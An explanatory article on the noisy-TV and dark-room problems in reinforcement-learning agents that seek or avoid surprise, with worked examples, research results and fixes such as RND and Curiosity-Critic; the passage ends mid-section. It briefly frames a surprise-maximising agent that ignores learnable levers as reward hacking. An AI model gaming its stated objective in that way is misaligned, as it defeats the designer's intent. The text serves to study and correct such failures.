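# Noisy-TV and dark-room failures in agents that seek or avoid surprise

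## What surprise means and how two kinds of agent get stuck

The noisy-TV and dark-room problems are failures of agents whose behaviour depends on how well they can predict what they observe. Designers sometimes reward an agent for observations it predicted badly, to make it explore. The idea is that bad predictions mark the places where it still has something to learn. The noisy-TV problem occurs when such an agent stops for good in front of a source of random noise, such as a television showing static, which stays unpredictable however long the agent watches. Other agents act to keep their observations predictable. The dark-room problem occurs when one of these agents settles in a place where nothing changes, such as an empty room with the lights off, and does nothing further.

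An agent is any system that repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions, such as a program playing a video game, a robot or, in some theories, an animal. Its policy is the rule that picks the next action from what it has observed so far. Many agents also have a predictive model, or world model, which assigns a probability to each observation that might follow a given action. In reinforcement learning, the agent adjusts its policy to collect more reward, a number that usually comes from a task, such as the points in a game. An intrinsic reward is one that the agent computes from its own model or experience, without needing a task.

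### Surprise and the quantities around it

Surprise (or surprisal) is a technical quantity. If the model gave probability p to what the agent then observed, the surprise of that observation, in bits, is

surprise = −log₂ p

An observation the model was certain of has a surprise of 0. A fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit, and one of 16 equally likely symbols has 4 bits, since 16 = 2⁴. Work on active inference, the theory that agents act to make their observations fit their model, often uses the natural logarithm instead, which gives surprise in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers*, for example, writes surprise as −ln p(o), where o is the observation.

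Surprise as a quantity has little to do with the feeling of surprise. If someone shuffles a pack of 52 cards and lays them out in a row, whatever order appears had a probability of 1 in 52 factorial, so its surprise is about 226 bits, yet nobody watching would feel surprised. Surprise also depends on both the observation and the model used to predict it. For a person who stacked the pack beforehand and knows the order, the same row has a surprise of 0. Surprises add up over a sequence because the probabilities of successive observations multiply, so we can speak of an agent's total surprise over many steps.

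Entropy is the average surprise of a source of observations, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because heads carries 0.15 bits of surprise and the rare tails carries 3.32. These figures assume a model with the right probabilities. An agent that takes the lopsided coin for a fair one has an average surprise of 1 bit, and the extra 0.53 bits come from its mistake.

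Many systems make a single guess instead of computing probabilities. Their prediction error is the distance between the guess and what happens, often squared. If the guess is 20 degrees and the thermometer reads 23, the squared error is 9. Squared error can stand in for surprise if the guess is treated as the centre of a bell curve of fixed width, because surprise is then the squared error times one constant plus another. This no longer works when the width should vary. A model that computes probabilities can spread them more widely for an erratic thermometer, which makes an extreme reading less surprising, but the squared error for that reading is the same however erratic the thermometer is.

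Neither surprise nor prediction error measures learning. Information gain does: it is the divergence from the agent's old beliefs to its new ones, which some authors call Bayesian surprise. For a set of hypotheses h,

information gain = Σ new(h) · log₂ [new(h) / old(h)]

Suppose a drawer holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin, and the agent takes one without looking. Before the first toss, it assigns a probability of 1/2 to each coin and therefore 3/4 to heads. If tails comes up, the surprise is 2 bits, and the agent gains 1 bit of information because it now knows it holds the fair coin. If heads comes up, the surprise is 0.42 bits, and the agent gains 0.08 bits of information as the probability of the two-headed coin rises from 1/2 to 2/3. On average, the toss produces 0.81 bits of surprise and 0.31 bits of information.

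The other half a bit is aleatoric uncertainty, which is unpredictability in the world itself. It would remain even for an observer who knew which coin was in play, because the fair coin has 1 bit of uncertainty and the two-headed coin has none, which averages to half a bit. The 0.31 bits are epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the agent's ignorance and can be removed by data. If the coin is fair, the first tails removes the epistemic part, but every later toss still carries a full bit of surprise. An agent rewarded for surprise is rewarded equally for both parts, so it keeps getting reward from the fair coin after it has nothing left to learn about it.

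### The noisy-TV problem

An exploring agent needs some way to lose interest in what it already knows, and prediction error seems to supply one. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built his first curious agents on that idea. In the earliest version, which Schmidhuber (2010) dates to 1990, the intrinsic reward was proportional to a world model's prediction errors. He presented the scheme in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991). A controller chooses the actions, and the world model predicts the next input. The controller receives reward whenever the prediction is wrong, so it learns to bring about situations that the model predicts badly. But the model trains on those same situations, so its errors and the reward shrink, and the controller moves on to something else. Schmidhuber called this last stage boredom. In his implementation,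 the network had an extra output unit that learned to predict the model's own error, and the controller's goal was to increase that unit's activity.

In a second paper of the same year, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), Schmidhuber pointed out the flaw in this loop. It depends on errors that fall with practice, but in a partly random environment some errors do not fall. The model keeps getting the random part wrong, so the controller keeps receiving reward for it and boredom never sets in, even though the model can't be expected to improve. The controller therefore ends up concentrating on what Schmidhuber called the "inherently unpredictable" parts of the environment. This is the noisy-TV problem, although the television example came later. Schmidhuber also noted that some parts of an environment follow a rule so complex that the model learns it only slowly, while other parts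 are easier to learn. An agent that considers only the size of its errors can't distinguish the complex parts from noise.

Schmidhuber reached this diagnosis by reasoning. The paper's experiment compared random search with his corrected system, which rewards improvement in prediction instead of prediction error. It did not test the older, error-seeking controller, so it did not measure how badly that controller performs when exposed to noise.

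### The dark-room problem

If the sign of the reward is reversed, the agent minimises surprise and avoids noise such as static. It could lower its surprise by learning how the world works, but it is easier to go where there is nothing to predict. In a dark and silent room, every observation is the same, so even the crudest model predicts it perfectly. Leaving could only increase the agent's total surprise, so it has no reason to do anything but stay.

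This problem is best known as an objection to the free energy principle, the claim that living things minimise a computable upper bound on surprise. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, quoted in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, argues that anyone who really wanted to reduce surprise would stay in a dark room and come out as little as possible. Few animals live like that, and doing so would be a biological dead end, so he concludes that perception and action must serve some further purpose.

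Accounts of the problem usually trace it to the mathematician David Mumford, who in 1992 proposed a theory of how areas of the cortex exchange signals. Higher areas send predictions to lower ones, and the lower areas send back only the features the predictions missed. Mumford described an ultimate stable state in which the predictions fit everything except the expected noise, and the cells that carry the errors do not fire. In a footnote he likened this state to Nirvana, a comparison he credited to Tai-Sing Lee, and suggested that the cortex is in some sense trying to reach it.

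That is more a precursor of the dark-room problem than a statement of it. Mumford presents perfect prediction as an ideal, without raising an objection or mentioning a dark room. A cortex could also reach his stable state by learning a busy world so thoroughly that little in it is surprising. The problem arises when the agent can choose what it observes, because it can then get perfect prediction immediately, without learning.

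Schmidhuber later compared the two cases in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007). Inputs soon become completely predictable for an agent that stays in the dark, while no model will ever find a pattern in a screen of white noise. Surprise, measured in bits, is lowest in the dark and highest in front of the noise. Schmidhuber ties interest to a model's progress, so he counts both situations as boring because neither agent's model can improve.

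### Three rooms and sixteen steps

We can quantify both failures in a small world with three rooms, where the agent observes one of 16 symbols at every step. The dark room always shows the symbol D, so its surprise is 0 bits. The TV shows any of the 16 symbols with equal probability, so every observation carries 4 bits of surprise, no matter how long the agent watches. The workshop has eight levers. Each lever always shows one fixed symbol, but the agent doesn't know at first which one, and gives equal probability to eight candidates, none of them D. The first pull of a lever therefore carries 3 bits of surprise, and every later pull of that lever carries 0. The levers' symbols are independent of each other, and two levers may show the same symbol.

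The agent knows all of this from the start except the levers' symbols, so its uncertainty about the TV is purely aleatoric and its uncertainty about an untried lever is purely epistemic. It has 16 steps, and moving between rooms takes no time.

| Policy | Total surprise (bits) | Levers learned | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the dark room | 16 × 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Watch only the TV | 16 × 4 = 64 | 0 | 0 |
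| Learn all levers, then watch the TV | 8 × 3 + 8 × 4 = 56 | 8 | 24 |
| Learn all levers, then repeat them | 8 × 3 + 8 × 0 = 24 | 8 | 24 |

An agent that maximises surprise watches the TV at every step and learns no levers. If it instead pulled k different levers once each and spent the remaining steps at the TV, its total would be 3k + 4(16 − k) = 64 − k bits, one bit less for each lever it learned. The last two policies in the table also show that the total is a poor measure of learning. Both teach the agent the same eight facts, but one scores 56 and the other 24, and the difference is entirely noise. If a designer rewarded surprise in the hope of getting an agent that knows its levers, the agent would get the best possible score and learn none of them. This is reward hacking in at least the loosest sense, because the agent scores well on the stated objective but fails at what the designer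 wanted.

An agent that minimises surprise chooses the dark room, where its total surprise is 0 bits. Pulling an unknown lever once would add 3 bits, and nothing later could offset them because no observation has a surprise below 0. If the agent already knew what each lever did, the workshop would be as good as the dark room, at 0 bits per step in either place. Even with a longer life, it would stay out of the workshop because learning what the levers do would add to its total surprise.

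The order stays the same if surprise is replaced with a simple prediction error, such as the number of wrong guesses the agent makes when it guesses a symbol at each step. Even the best guess about the TV is wrong 15 times in 16, and a guess about an untried lever is wrong 7 times in 8. Over 16 steps, the expected number of wrong guesses is 15 for the TV alone, 14.5 for the levers followed by the TV, 7 for the levers followed by repetition, and 0 for the dark room.

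Schmidhuber used a similar world of boxes to explain his own proposal. Red boxes hold something the agent can learn and blue boxes hold white noise, so the controller only has to learn to open the next unopened red box. The equivalent here is to pull each untried lever in turn, which neither the agent that maximises surprise nor the one that minimises it does.

The maximiser ignores the levers only because a new lever carries 3 bits and the TV carries 4. If each lever could hide any one of 32 symbols and the TV still drew from 16, a first pull would carry 5 bits. Learning all the levers and then watching the TV would total 72 bits, against 64 for the TV alone, so the maximiser would pull every lever first. A surprise-seeking agent can therefore learn a good deal before it gets stuck. It would still end at the TV, because the eight levers offer only eight first pulls, while the TV stays unpredictable.

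The dark room's score of 0 also depends on the assumption that the agent's probabilities only describe what each room shows. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* rejects that assumption for living things. It argues that an animal's model includes expectations from evolution and experience, such as an aversion to dehydration, which the agent in the three rooms lacks. Under such a model, a long stay in a dark room would be highly surprising.

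## Why an agent paid for prediction error stops at a source of noise

An agent that earns reward for prediction error works like Schmidhuber's first curious agents. Its model predicts the next observation, and the prediction error becomes the reward. Training reduces the model's error and makes the policy favour actions that led to large errors. In a predictable world, the reward at each place falls towards zero as the model learns, so the policy has to move on to other places to earn more.

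### What training leaves behind

The loop breaks down because training can remove only part of the error. Suppose the model's guess for some number x is m, and x varies around an average of μ. Then

expected squared error = (m − μ)² + variance of x

The error x − m is the sum of two terms: x − μ, the difference between the outcome and its average, and μ − m, the difference between that average and the model's guess. Squaring the sum gives the square of each term plus twice the product of the terms. The product averages to zero because x − μ averages to zero and μ − m is fixed. The expected squared error is therefore (μ − m)², the model's own error, plus the average of (x − μ)², which is the variance. Training changes only m, so it can at best bring m to μ, which leaves an expected squared error equal to the variance.

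Suppose a lever always sets a lamp to a brightness of 10, while a TV shows a brightness of 0 or 10 with equal probability. The TV's average is 5 and its variance is 25. The model initially predicts 0 for both, and each round of training halves the distance between its prediction and the true average.

| Rounds of training | Expected reward at the lever | Expected reward at the TV |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25 + 25 = 50 |
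| 1 | 25 | 6.25 + 25 = 31.25 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 1.56 + 25 = 26.56 |
| 3 | 1.56 | 0.39 + 25 = 25.39 |
| Many | 0 | 0 + 25 = 25 |

The lever gives twice as much reward as the TV at first, but less after a single round of training. However often the agent pulls it, the lever gives at most about 133 in total, while the TV gives at least 25 on average at every step. If the agent is at the TV and the nearest new lever is 20 steps away, it would lose about 500 in reward by walking there, so a policy that maximises total reward stays at the TV.

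The same thing happens if the reward is surprise in bits. With the lopsided coin from the previous section, training would remove the 0.53 bits due to the agent's mistake and leave the 0.47 bits of entropy. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) points out that even an agent with a perfect model would expect a reward equal to the entropy of each transition, so it would seek out the transitions with the highest entropy.

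In practice, the error left after training includes more than the variance. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, use "noise floor" for the error that no model could remove, and note that a network with limited size and training time also makes some errors that a better model would not. Burda and colleagues add that the agent may not observe everything the outcome depends on. An agent can therefore get stuck at something that isn't random, because it gets the same reward for an error its model can't reduce, whatever the cause.

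### Noise that is simply there and noise the agent triggers

A TV can distract an agent by showing static regardless of what the agent does, or by showing a new random picture only when the agent presses a button on the remote control. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, call these state noise and action-triggered noise. A method can handle one and fail on the other, as did the best-known early attempt to fix the problem in deep reinforcement learning.

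*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) introduced the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), which is meant to keep an agent from seeking out irrelevant noise. The paper gives the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. Nobody can predict the position of every leaf, so an agent that predicts pixels would keep earning reward for watching them. The paper divides whatever changes an agent's observations into things the agent can control, things it can't control but that affect it (such as a vehicle with another driver), and things it can't control that don't affect it, like the leaves. ICM is meant to predict the first two kinds and ignore the third.

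ICM tries to do this by predicting features of the image instead of the image itself. One network, the encoder, turns each observation into a list of numbers, written φ. A second network, the inverse model, receives φ for two successive observations and has to work out which action the agent took between them. The agent trains these two networks together. A third network, the forward model, receives φ for the current observation and the chosen action, and predicts φ for the next observation. The reward is its squared error,

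reward = (η/2) · ‖predicted φ(next) − actual φ(next)‖²

where η is a constant that sets the scale.

The leaves move in the same way whether the agent steps forward or turns left, so they don't help the inverse model infer which action the agent took. Training the inverse model therefore doesn't require the encoder to represent them. If φ omits them, the forward model doesn't have to predict them and the agent gets no reward for their movement. But φ may still include them, because the inverse model's task doesn't penalise useless detail.

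The remote control is different, because a sudden change of picture shows that the agent pressed the button. The most direct way to detect a press is to compare the screen before and after, and features that allow this comparison have to record something about the picture. The forward model must then predict those features for the next picture, which it can't do because that picture is chosen at random. The picture now counts as something the agent controls, in the sense that pressing the button changes it, even though the agent can't choose what appears.

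The filter may also remove important parts of the environment that the agent can't immediately affect, as Burda and colleagues warn in their large-scale study. Another driver's vehicle may be one such part, since the inverse model can often identify the agent's action without information about it.

Pathak and colleagues tested ICM only against noise that the agent's actions did not affect. Their agent had to find a vest in a nine-room maze built from the game Doom, starting about 270 steps away by the shortest route. They replaced 40% of the image with white noise, and the agent with ICM still solved the task. An otherwise similar agent that predicted pixels did much worse, although it had solved the same task without the noise.

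### A television in a maze

Burda and colleagues ran the missing test a year later in a simulated 3D maze. The maze had nine rooms, and the agent could move forward, turn its view 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It started in the room furthest from the goal and received a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. With the task reward alone, it never found the goal. When the researchers added a reward for prediction error, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. They then put a TV in the maze and gave the agent a remote control, an extra action that switched the TV to a random channel.

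The study had already compared four kinds of features for the model to predict: raw pixels, random features (the output of a network that keeps its random starting weights), features from a variational autoencoder (a network that learns to compress images), and the inverse-dynamics features of ICM. In video games, pixels had worked badly everywhere and the autoencoder's features had been somewhat unstable, so the maze experiment used random and inverse-dynamics features.

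The TV slowed learning "drastically", although in some long runs the agents eventually reached the goal consistently. The agents also had a task reward. Once they found it, they had a reason to leave the TV, so we can't tell from this experiment how long a purely curious agent would have kept changing channels.

Prediction error looked far better as a reward in most of the study. Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games and Super Mario Bros. Outside the maze experiments and a few side tests, the agents received no task reward and no signal that a game had ended, and the researchers used the score only to measure results. Agents using inverse-dynamics features outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and agents using random features did so in 70%. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered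 11 levels.

Burda and colleagues did not see agents stuck at noise in the games, which is why they built the maze. They suggest that game designers, who want to keep players interested, tend to put new things along the path to a higher score. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Each hit scores points and leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks that is harder to predict, so the agent collects points while it pursues prediction error. Staying alive also earned more reward, because when the agent ran out of lives, the game went back to a beginning that the model already predicted well. The games had few lasting sources of randomness, so the parts that remained unpredictable were presumably mostly those the agent had not reached yet.

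Score and prediction error did not agree in every game. In some, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent did worse than random play. In two-player Pong, with curiosity-driven agents controlling both paddles, the rallies grew so long that the emulator broke down and began to cycle randomly through background colours.

### An agent that shoots at nothing

An action in an ordinary game can also work like the remote control. In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) trained ICM agents in DMLab, a simulator that builds a new maze with new wall textures for every episode. The standard actions, which were not chosen to expose this weakness, include firing a gun. In mazes where task rewards were very rare, the agents learned to fire until they ran out of ammunition, because each shot changed the view in ways their models predicted badly.

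They then removed the task reward, divided the maze into a grid, and counted how many cells each agent visited in an episode. All of these agents use the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, and the agent that used PPO alone had no reward to learn from in this test.

| Agent | Coverage with the fire action | Coverage without it |
|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 191 | 217 |
| PPO with ICM | 72 | 87 |
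| PPO with a reachability bonus | 475 | 492 |
| PPO paid for each new grid cell | 796 | 795 |

Averaged over 30 runs, the ICM agent covered less than half as much ground as an agent with no reward. Its coverage rose early in training and then declined, as we would expect from the two stages in the lamp example.

Removing the gun barely helped. Savinov and colleagues conjecture from videos that the agent stayed close to walls with varied textures because its view changes most from one step to the next there, which makes prediction harder. Walls aren't random, so the model's prediction error persists there for other reasons. The new textures in every episode probably contributed, because the model could never finish learning them. The same ICM method had reached a 100% success rate in a fixed Doom maze where the agent could only move and turn, so its failure depended heavily on the environment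 and the available actions.

Savinov and colleagues proposed the reachability bonus in the table. The agent keeps a memory of observations from the current episode, and a network estimates whether the agent could reach the present observation from any of them within a few steps. The agent receives a bonus only if the network estimates that it could not. A new TV channel or a gunshot is one step away from the previous observation, so the agent gets no bonus for it, however unpredictable the picture is.

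Savinov and colleagues describe the agent in the maze with the TV as switching channels forever. This overstates the original result, since some agents in that study went on to reach the goal.

### Random network distillation

A different response is to leave the next observation alone and give the model a prediction task with no randomness in it. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, began by listing four reasons why a prediction error can be high:

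1. The model has seen too few similar examples, which is epistemic uncertainty.
2. The thing it has to predict is random, which is aleatoric uncertainty.
3. The model lacks necessary information or is too simple for the task.
4. The model could represent the right answer, but training fails to find it.

Prediction error is useful for exploration only when it comes from a lack of examples, because it then marks places the agent has rarely been. Prediction error that comes from randomness produces the noisy-TV problem.

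Random network distillation (RND) uses two networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation into a list of numbers. The predictor network sees the same observation and learns to reproduce the target's output. If f is the target and f̂ the predictor, then

reward = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

where x is the observation the agent has just reached. The target always gives the same output for the same observation, so there is no randomness in the answer. The predictor can also have a design that is able to represent the target exactly, so it is not too simple for the task. RND therefore removes the second and third causes, according to Burda and colleagues. A lack of examples still raises the reward, as intended, and training can still fail to find the right answer. In a test on images of handwritten digits, the predictor's error on one kind of digit fell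 as the number of training examples of that digit rose, which is the behaviour a novelty bonus needs.

One experiment compared RND with an agent that differed only in having to predict the random features of the next observation from the current observation and its action. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with rare rewards in which the player explores a temple full of traps, RND reached a final average score of 8,152, while the agent that predicted the next observation's features reached 400. PPO without an exploration bonus reached 2,497.

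Noise explains what happened to the agent that scored 400. The experiment used sticky actions, meaning the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. When the agent stood next to the boundary between two rooms, no model could predict whether its next step would take it across. The two outcomes look very different on the screen, so the prediction error stayed high and the agent kept going back and forth between the rooms. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Private Eye and Pitfall!. Their large-scale study, two months earlier, had found nothing of the kind in games. A little randomness in the controls was enough to cause this behaviour, provided the agent could stand where that randomness greatly changed what appeared on the screen.

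Once the RND agent had collected all the rewards it could get reliably, it often settled into interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, went in and out between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues call this "dancing with skulls" and suggest that it may occur because such situations are difficult to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience. If they are right, the cause is a lack of examples rather than noise. The bonus would be working as designed, rewarding the agent for visiting places that stay unfamiliar because they are hard to survive in.

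### Why counting visits does not help

We can instead reward the agent for going where it has rarely been, which works if the TV is simple. In a world with a limited number of states, the agent can count its visits to each state and receive a bonus of 1/√n on the nth visit. The TV in the previous section's three-room world has 16 symbols, so after 16,000 steps the agent has seen each one about 1,000 times and the bonus has dropped to about 0.03.

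With static, the bonus never drops. A screen of only 10 by 10 pixels, each black or white, can show 2¹⁰⁰ different frames, or about 10³⁰. An agent that watched 60 frames a second for a century would see about 190 billion frames, almost certainly without a repeat. Every frame would have a count of 1 and earn the full bonus. Pathak and colleagues noted in 2017 that, for this reason, schemes that count visits have the same fault as pixel prediction.

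Images from a game or a camera rarely repeat exactly, so designers use substitutes for exact counts. One is the pseudo-count, which uses a statistical model of past observations to give a new observation a higher count the more it resembles earlier ones. This helps with static only if the model treats one frame of static as similar to another.

RND is a substitute of the same kind. Its target gives a fixed output for each observation, so the target adds no randomness. But static supplies a new observation at every step, one the predictor has never trained on, so the reward for watching static depends on how well the predictor generalises from earlier frames.

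Even a TV with few pictures can delay a novelty-seeking agent if the picture is part of the state, because each position with a view of the TV then counts as a separate state for every picture. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) added a noisy TV to a grid world, which brought the number of states to 371, and compared an RND agent with one that learns to reach a given goal and has no novelty bonus. The RND agent visited 91% of the states and the goal-reaching agent 36%. The share of states visited is the usual measure of exploration, but many of the extra states differed only in what the TV was showing. RND also spent two to four times as much of each episode in the TV's room. The TV had a small effect on the task, reducing success by about 11% for RND and 8% for the goal-reaching agent.

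### What later experiments found

Since the experiments of 2017 and 2018, researchers have repeated the test with newer methods, mostly using noise that the agent triggers. Hou and colleagues used a simulated car that has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley. They gave the agent an extra control that, when switched on, froze the car and replaced its true observation with random numbers. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and measured how many the agent visited, over five runs per method. With inverse-dynamics features, as in ICM, coverage fell from 90.9% without the extra control to 12.8% with it. RND's coverage fell from 45.5% to 28.0%. This is a severe test because the car can't move while the noise is on, so any attraction to noise directly reduces coverage.

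Hou and colleagues also tried both kinds of noise in a 3D maze. In one version, a wall in the middle room always showed random pixels. In the other, choosing to do nothing replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. The established methods they compared performed worse with noise, particularly when the agent triggered it. One of them, EDT, measures novelty by the number of steps between two observations, similar to Savinov and colleagues' reachability bonus. In a separate test with handwritten digits, EDT kept giving more reward for random changes of digit than for predictable ones. A network has to learn to estimate the number of steps, and noise can disrupt that learning.

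Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, ran a broader comparison of agents that differed only in their intrinsic reward. All of them used DreamerV2, which learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined sequences of steps. In three grid-world tasks with noise that depended on the agent's actions, ICM and RND dropped to almost no successes. So did APT, which rewards the agent for visiting a wide variety of states, and E3B, which rewards observations unlike those earlier in the same episode. General weakness doesn't explain APT's failure, because in one of these tasks it had been the best method without noise, with about twice as many successes as the method that Joseph and colleagues propose.

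The results were less clear in a simulated maze with a four-legged robot. RND, APT and E3B stayed near the start when noise was present, but they had also made little progress without it. ICM explored the clean maze reasonably well and stalled only when there was noise, so its result is better evidence of the noisy-TV problem in this task.

One exception was a puzzle in which pressing a button switches that button and its neighbours. RND kept most of its coverage there despite the noise, and ICM and APT lost only a moderate amount. Joseph and colleagues do not establish why the distractor had less effect than in the other tasks. The variance left over after training guarantees a lasting reward for noise, but how much exploration an agent loses also depends on how that reward compares with the other rewards available.

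## Rewarding what can be learned instead of what is unpredictable

Training can remove the prediction error caused by a model's ignorance, but not the error caused by randomness in what it predicts. An agent rewarded for its total error can therefore stay at a source of noise. The obvious fix is to reward only the error that training can remove, but the agent sees one error at a time and can't distinguish an error caused by chance from one caused by ignorance. Researchers have tried tracking whether the error falls, estimating the noise and subtracting it, and measuring how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs.

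### Learning progress

Schmidhuber's corrected scheme of 1991 rewards learning progress, the fall in a model's prediction error. In the lamp example, the expected squared error at the lever falls from 100 to 25 to 6.25, so the first two rounds of training earn rewards of 75 and 18.75. At the TV, the error falls from 50 to 31.25 to 26.56, which earns 18.75 and 4.69. The rewards add up to the first error minus the last, so the lever can give 100 in total and the TV only 25. The agent prefers the lever from the start, and the TV can delay it only temporarily.

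This calculation uses expected errors, which a real agent doesn't have. The simplest substitute, as Bhaskara and Wang describe it, measures the error on one observation, trains the model on that observation, and measures the error on it again:

reward = error before training − error after training

Because both errors come from the same observation, this method can reward the agent for fitting its model to noise. Suppose the model has already reached the best guess for the TV, a brightness of 5, and the TV then shows 10. The squared error is 25. Training moves the guess halfway to the observation, to 7.5, where the squared error is 6.25, so the agent receives a reward of 18.75. But the new guess is worse, because the expected error on the next picture has risen from 25 to 31.25.

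Halving a distance divides its square by four, so in this example the reward is always three quarters of the squared error. An agent with this reward would therefore rank the lever and the TV exactly as an agent rewarded for prediction error does. Smaller training steps would reduce the reward at both places by the same factor, without changing the ranking. Neural networks are more complicated, because training on one situation also changes their predictions in others, but the weakness isn't limited to this example. A model trained on an observation will usually predict that observation better afterwards, whether or not it has learned anything general.

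Judging the new model on more than the latest observation avoids this problem. In Schmidhuber's later account, from 2010, the reward is compression progress: the number of bits an improved model saves in storing the agent's history. A change that suits only the latest observation brings little reward, because it makes earlier observations harder to predict. However, the agent has to run its model over the whole history after every update, so the total computation grows with the square of the number of steps.

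Bhaskara and Wang found a cheaper route to nearly the same quantity. Suppose that after every update, the agent earns the fall in error summed over every transition it has ever visited. Over its lifetime, each transition then contributes a series of falls, and the intermediate errors cancel. What remains is the error on the day of the visit minus the error at the end of training. The agent can therefore collect the same total by earning, once per visit,

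reward = current error − error the model will still make when training is over

The cancellation is exact only if the agent values late rewards as much as early ones, and the final error is not known in advance. With those two caveats, progress over the whole history reduces to the current error minus a noise floor, which the agent can try to estimate.

### Estimating the noise and subtracting it

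Bhaskara and Wang estimate the noise floor with a second network, the critic. After each update of the world model, the critic learns to predict the model's remaining error from the agent's position and action. They argue that this is easier than predicting the next observation, because the critic only has to learn how hard a situation is to predict. The critic also tends to correct its own underestimates. If it underestimates the noise somewhere, the reward there stays high, so the agent keeps returning, and each visit gives the critic another example that raises its estimate.

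The researchers tested the method, Curiosity-Critic, in a 30-by-30 grid of cells. Each cell in one half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the other half shows a new random pattern at every visit. The agent starts on the random side of the boundary. After 35,000 steps, they measured how far the world model's predictions were from the true patterns in the fixed half, averaged over five runs.

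| What the agent earns reward for | Final error on the fixed half |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| RND, with the position as input | 2.22 |
| RND, with the pattern as input | 6.84 |
| Prediction error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus the true noise floor | 1.74 |

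A model that guesses 0.5 for every pixel has an error of √(200 × 0.25), or 7.07. The agent rewarded for prediction error ended with an error of 7.11, so its model had learned essentially nothing about the learnable half of the grid. Rewarding one-step learning progress prevented this failure, but the agent still did worse than one moving at random. Random movement does well here because the grid has no walls, so a wandering agent soon drifts into the fixed half.

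The two RND results differ because the agents received different inputs. An RND agent that sees only its position never encounters the noise, while one that sees the patterns treats every random pattern as new. Curiosity-Critic's world model also received the position, which made the two halves easy to tell apart in this experiment. In the last 5,000 steps, the agent with the critic spent 71% of its time in the fixed half, compared with 95% for an agent that received the true noise floor. The critic came within 5% of the true floor in the random half by step 400.

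Curiosity-Critic is one of the newest fixes, with results from April 2026, but those results come from a single small grid. Bhaskara and Wang left methods that need several world models out of the experiment, so we can't tell from it whether a critic is better than those methods. They name Atari games and simulated robots as the next tests.

An earlier method of the same family has the world model predict the noise itself. Mavor-Parker and colleagues introduced it in *How to Stay Curious While Avoiding Noisy TVs Using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2022), and called the agent an aleatoric mapping agent (AMA). Its network has two outputs: a guess at the next observation, and an estimate of how much that observation varies around the guess. In the notation of Hou and colleagues,

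reward = ‖next observation − guess‖² − λ · estimated variance

where λ sets how much of the estimated noise to subtract. Once both outputs are accurate and λ is 1, the TV in the lamp example gives 25 − 25 = 0 on average.

This method can fail before the network's outputs are accurate. Early on, the lever produces squared errors of 100, and a few such errors aren't enough to show whether the lever is erratic or the network's prediction is bad. If the network attributes the errors to variance, its variance estimate cancels the reward and the agent abandons something it could have learned. If the network underestimates the TV's variance, the agent stays there until the estimate rises enough to cancel the reward. Hou and colleagues observed a similar delay in a test with handwritten digits, where an image of a 0 always led to the same image and an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to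 9. AMA's rewards for both transitions took about 400 training steps to reach zero, and until then an agent would have preferred the random digits.

The agent in *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett et al., 2023) instead waits until it has seen the outcome, extracts a summary of the part it could not have predicted, and gives that summary to the predictor as an extra input. If the TV has just shown a brightness of 10, the summary amounts to "it came up bright". With this summary, the predictor gets the brightness exactly right, so its error, and therefore the reward, can fall to zero.

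However, if the summary also contained the lever's brightness, the predictor would never have to learn what the lever does, and the agent would get no reward for trying it. The method therefore has to keep the summary independent of the situation and the action. This excludes the lever's brightness, which depends on which lever the agent pulled, but allows the TV's brightness, which doesn't depend on anything the agent did. The method works only as well as the agent learns to keep the summary independent, and it has to learn this from the same limited data as everything else.

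### Information gain at a television with unknown odds

Information gain comes closer to what a designer wants from curiosity, because it directly measures the change in the agent's beliefs. In the three-room world, watching the TV produced no information gain, because the agent knew the odds of the TV's 16 symbols from the start. A more realistic agent has to learn the odds, so watching the TV does produce information gain at first.

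We can work out how much. The expected information gain from the next look equals the agent's expected surprise minus the surprise it would expect if it knew the true odds. If p is the true probability of a symbol and q the agent's estimate, that difference is

Σ p · ln(p / q) ≈ Σ (q − p)² / 2p

in nats, as long as the estimates are fairly close. After n looks, the share of looks that showed a given symbol varies around p with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Putting this in place of (q − p)² leaves

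Σ (1 − p) / 2n = (16 − 1) / 2n = 7.5 / n nats

Because the symbols' probabilities add up to 1, the formula depends on the number of symbols but not on how likely each one is, so it also holds for a TV that favours some symbols. At n = 100, it gives 0.075 nats, or about 0.11 bits.

The formula is an approximation for large n. We can calculate the gain exactly for an agent that starts by treating every possible set of odds as equally likely. The table assumes that the 16 symbols have come up about equally often so far.

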